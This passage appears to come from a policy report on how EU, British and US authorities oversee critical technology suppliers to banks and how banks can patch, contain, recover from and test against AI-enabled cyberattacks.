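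Regulators' powers are also limited outside the EU. Their control over cloud providers could still be limited even though the Dora list names some suppliers' EU subsidiaries, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). Overseers can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the host country doesn't object. The AWS outage of October 2025 began in Virginia, so a full investigation would have needed American cooperation.

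OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Overseers could then ask how a developer would keep its service running for banks, but they would have no power over a foreign government that ordered the developer to cut the banks off.

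### British and American powers

Britain had designated nine critical third parties by December 2026. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle came under oversight on 13 July. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Bottomline and Form3 provide payment technology, so the second group extends the regime beyond cloud providers to companies more directly involved in payments.

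The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee these suppliers. They can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). The rules require suppliers to run scenario tests, assess themselves and report at several stages of an incident, and the regulators can commission reviews by outside experts (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, 2026). The regulators can also direct a supplier to take a particular step, criticise it publicly or restrict its work for financial firms, but they can't fine it.

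British regulators have the legal power to order repairs that EU overseers can only recommend. But the British powers cover only the services that matter to the financial system, and carrying out an order may depend on engineers in the United States, because most of the first four designated companies are Irish or Luxembourg subsidiaries of American groups.

Designation could also make banks complacent if they took it as an endorsement of the supplier. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) warns that designation is not the same as authorisation, and that banks must still check their suppliers and plan for failures. From 2027, British firms will have to report more about the suppliers they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

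The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US federal bank regulators examine a supplier's work for a bank as if the bank were doing it on its own premises, without first designating the supplier. The law applies to core banking suppliers such as Jack Henry, which signed a formal agreement with three regulators to improve its disaster recovery after Hurricane Sandy disrupted one of its processing centres in 2012.

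Its coverage of newer suppliers is less clear. The Act lists tasks such as posting cheques and calculating interest, along with "similar functions", and lawyers can dispute whether renting out a virtual machine is one of these. Regulators share their examination reports with a supplier's client banks but not with the public, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the examinations are.

Credit unions have less protection. Their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, lost its temporary power to examine suppliers at the end of 2001 and has repeatedly asked Congress to restore it. Many victims of the attacks on Ongoing Operations and Marquis were credit unions.

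| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which suppliers | 19 designated companies | Nine designated companies | Companies that perform covered services for banks |
| Information and inspection | Yes, with fines for refusal | Yes | Yes, through examinations |
| Power to order a repair | No, only to recommend it | Yes | Yes, for covered services |
| Main gap | Foreign premises and unlisted suppliers | Foreign operations and undesignated suppliers | Unclear cover for cloud services, none for credit unions' suppliers |

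Neither European list includes CrowdStrike or N-able, although a fault in either company's software can affect many banks at once. Authorities could add them, but listing every shared program would leave overseers little time for each. The British government expects its list to stay short.

### What supervisors asked banks to do in 2026

Supervisors have mostly pressed banks, over which they have much stronger powers than over providers. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told boards to understand the risk from frontier AI well enough to direct the response. It said firms should fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, and know which outside programs and open-source libraries they use. They should also limit what an attacker can reach and be able to recover quickly.

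The statement sets no deadlines, and the three authorities say it reinforces existing messages, so a bank could claim to comply without changing much. According to Crisanto and colleagues, a joint group of British firms and authorities issued more specific guidance in June and expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases hours.

In its July letter, the ECB told the chief executives of large euro area banks to submit an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and deadlines for each measure. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the ECB will also compare the plans across banks. That comparison could reveal shared dependencies, such as that of the 40 banks that all rely on one specialist firm, provided banks name the firms they depend on in their plans.

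The ECB's latest annual review found cyber or technology deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The 92 percent figure is a weak measure of danger, since even a well-run bank can have one deficiency. The scores are more worrying because they reflect the supervisor's overall judgement.

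Germany's BaFin has a new division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than full reviews. Their speed suits a threat that changes every few months, although a short inspection can easily miss a hidden dependency.

American regulators had set no formal expectations by late May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). The White House has instead created a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate how companies and agencies find, confirm and patch flaws in critical infrastructure. This addresses a different part of the incentive problem, which is that no single bank gains enough from searching shared software for flaws to pay for the search.

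### Fast patching and change control

Banks object that supervisors want them to patch within days but also punish them for untested changes. The joint statement asks firms to speed up "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", which leaves each bank to decide how to balance speed against testing.

The rules conflict less than banks suggest. DORA's detailed standards require banks to test and approve changes, but they also let banks install emergency changes, including patches, and document and review them afterwards.

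Emergency patches become a problem when they are no longer rare. If each has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious outage, a bank that installs five a year has about a 5 percent chance of at least one outage. With 100 a year, the chance is 63 percent. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade association, warns of "change fatigue", in which staff face more changes than they can handle safely.

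Supervisors could say in advance how they will treat a bank whose urgent patch causes a short outage. They could ask whether the bank tried the patch on a few machines first and had a tested way to reverse it. A bank that did both has behaved responsibly even if the patch fails. Without such assurance, managers may delay urgent patches, because they are more likely to be blamed for an outage they caused than for an attack that might not happen.

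Banks also depend on software makers to produce good patches in time. Clancy (2026) reports in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European authorities heard calls in early December to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The complaint is partly fair, since a bank can't install a patch that doesn't exist and pays for extra testing when a maker releases a bad one. But banks also leave many available patches uninstalled, so better patches from the makers would solve only part of the problem.

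Financial supervisors have few tools to make providers fix software vulnerabilities. DORA lets them make recommendations to Microsoft or Google but not set a deadline for a patch. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring makers of digital products to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. But most of its duties are due to apply only from December 2027, and it largely exempts volunteers who maintain open-source software.

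### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Because some flaws will remain unfixed, banks also need to limit the damage when an attacker gets in. Security specialists call the maximum damage a single breach can cause its "blast radius".

Dividing a bank's network into segments does little to contain an intruder unless the bank also separates the accounts that manage the segments. On an undivided network of 1,000 servers, an intruder on any one server can try to reach the other 999. If the bank divides the network into ten segments of 100, with strict controls between them, the intruder can at first reach only 99 others. But if one administrator's password works in every segment, an intruder who steals it can reach all 1,000 servers.

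The usual principle is to give each person and program only the access they need. An administrator might receive special rights for one hour to do a particular job, and a second person might have to approve any change to payment limits. These controls slow ordinary work, so staff often end up with permanent rights they seldom use.

Payment limits reduce how much money an attacker can steal. If the middleware account can send at most £3 million an hour and staff need two hours to stop an attack, a thief can take no more than £6 million through it. The limit could also delay wages on a busy payday, so the bank would have to raise it at predictable times and watch the account more closely then.

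AI agents inside the bank need limits too, because an attacker who takes over an agent gains whatever access it has. Crisanto and colleagues list four controls: inventories of agents, logs of their activity, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop them.

Barriers alone probably won't stop a capable model for long. A later version of Mythos Preview took over AISI's four-segment network more often than not, though nobody was defending the network. Barriers help most when they force an intruder to make more attempts while someone who can respond is watching.

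### Rebuilding from clean machines

When containment fails, a bank may have to rebuild its systems while assuming that the intruder left ways to return. The rebuild starts from backups that the intruder couldn't alter. Some banks keep copies on storage that blocks changes for a fixed period, or in a vault that connects to the main network only while it receives new data. The vault needs its own administrators and passwords, because otherwise someone who controls the bank's main identity system could also delete the backups.

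In the United States, an industry programme called Sheltered Harbor sets a common format for protected copies of customers' account data. Each participating bank stores a copy every night, so that another firm could restore basic services if the bank couldn't.

After containing an attack, staff wipe the machines and reinstall everything from trusted copies, which specialists call bare-metal recovery. They usually begin with the identity system, because the other systems rely on it to check who is allowed to log in. In 2017, the NotPetya attack destroyed all but one of the shipping company Maersk's copies of its identity system. The remaining copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. A bank might need longer, since it would also have to prove that its balances were right.

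Choosing which backup to use is difficult because a bank may need to restore its programs from an earlier date than its data. Suppose an attacker enters on 1 March, begins altering balances on 20 March and is discovered on 10 April. The last clean copy of the balances is from 19 March, but any copy of the programs made since 1 March may contain the attacker's back door, so the bank needs a copy from before that date. It then has to patch those programs before using them, because they may still have the flaw that let the attacker in.

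### Checking that the balances are right

The bank in this example must also add 22 days of transactions to the balances of 19 March. For each account, the calculation is simple:

correct balance = last trusted balance + genuine money in − genuine money out

The difficulty is deciding which transactions are genuine. At two million a day, 22 days of transactions leave 44 million to process. If 0.1 percent don't match other records, staff have to investigate 44,000. A team of 200 people who each resolve 40 a day would need five and a half days.

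Records held outside the bank are very useful for checking its books. The central bank records how much moved through the bank's settlement account, and payment systems, card networks and other banks keep their own transaction records. If the bank's books show £48 million paid to another bank but the outside records show £47 million, at least one set of records is wrong.

These checks are weakest for transfers between two customers of the same bank. If an attacker moves £500 from one customer's balance to another's, the bank's total is unchanged and no other institution has a record of the transfer. The bank then depends on protected logs of customers' instructions, or on customers noticing the change. It could reopen accounts in stages, starting with those it has checked and limiting withdrawals from the rest.

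### When a deadline makes things worse

An impact tolerance is the longest disruption to an important service that a firm or authority will accept. A bank might set a limit of 24 hours for an outage in outgoing payments, because after that some customers would miss wages or house purchases. It then has to show that it could restore the service within that time in a severe but plausible incident. British rules have required this of banks since March 2025.

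This is useful because it starts from the harm to customers. A bank can also meet its tolerance without repairing the main system, for example by sending urgent payments from a simple standby system. But a strict deadline can do harm when the data may be false.

Suppose the bank stops payments at 9 a.m. on Monday. It could restore Sunday night's copy of its data and reopen at 6 p.m., with a 20 percent chance that the copy is corrupted. Or it could keep checking until noon on Wednesday, which reduces the chance to 2 percent. Each day of closure causes £10 million of harm. Reopening with corrupted data causes £200 million, because the bank would send final payments based on false balances and spread the errors to others.

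Reopening on Monday has an expected cost of about £44 million, of which £40 million comes from the risk of corruption. Waiting until Wednesday costs about £25 million, even though it breaks the 24-hour tolerance by more than a day. With these figures, reopening on Monday is better only if the chance of corruption is below about 11 percent. A standby that handled the most urgent payments would further reduce the cost of waiting.

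International guidance from 2016 expects financial market infrastructures to be able to resume critical operations safely within two hours of a cyberattack, but also to use their judgement so that restarting doesn't increase the danger. The two-hour goal is realistic if a clean second copy of the records is ready, but much less so if the attacker has altered the records, because the second site normally copies the first, including any alterations.

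### Paying without the usual systems

While a bank or payment system is down, people still need to buy food and firms still need to pay wages, but few countries are ready for this. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) reports a survey of 25 central banks published on 1 December. More than 70 percent said a 24-hour outage at their country's largest payment provider would seriously threaten financial stability, and 92 percent said offline payment options were unavailable or limited.

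The survey is small, and one of its publishers, Giesecke+Devrient, benefits from concern about outages because it makes banknotes and sells payment technology. Still, the result fits other evidence. Federal Reserve staff found no fully offline digital payment system in operation in 2024. Services sold as offline often store the transaction and complete it once the connection returns.

Offline payments are hard to build because a shop without a connection can't check a central record. If a phone holds £50 in digital money, its owner might copy the phone's memory, spend the £50 in one shop, restore the copy and spend it again in another. Both payments look valid until the shops reconnect. Secure chips make this difficult and low spending limits reduce the loss, but somebody still has to bear whatever loss remains. In the survey, 71 percent of central banks named offline payments among the issues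 most in need of public intervention, perhaps because no private firm wants to bear that loss.

When ransomware hit the American payment processor BridgePay in February 2026, some shops and local governments fell back on accepting only cash. Cash works for groceries if people have notes or the cash machines are running, but not for paying a company's 5,000 employees. Banks that have arranged it beforehand can send some large payments by hand, as the customers of the attacked Fedwire provider did.

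### How well recovery has worked in tests

The ECB ran the largest public test of recovery in 2024. It asked 109 banks to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and supplied evidence, but only 28 had to carry out an actual recovery and host a visit from supervisors.

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them, make sure they could meet their own recovery targets, and properly assess their dependence on outside technology suppliers. The ECB didn't publish results for individual banks or say how many would have reopened on time. Each bank also responded on its own, so the test couldn't show what would happen if dozens needed the same specialists in the same week.

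In the Bank of England's 2022 test, firms had to respond to an attack that corrupted retail payment records. The tolerance was to complete payments by the end of the day they were due, but the Bank accepted that after such an attack, resuming in time could do more harm than missing the deadline. The exercise was valuable because it made firms discuss that decision in advance, but it took place on paper and didn't show whether they could rebuild their records.

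Tests with AI-enabled attackers are only beginning. According to UK Finance, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, its programmes in which security specialists attack a firm's systems as real intruders would. The Bank wants to emphasise attacks that disrupt several firms at once and leave less time to respond. Hong Kong's central bank is developing a new framework to test recovery and has encouraged banks to practise for AI-driven attacks. By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have published results from a sector-wide exercise simulating AI-enabled attacks.
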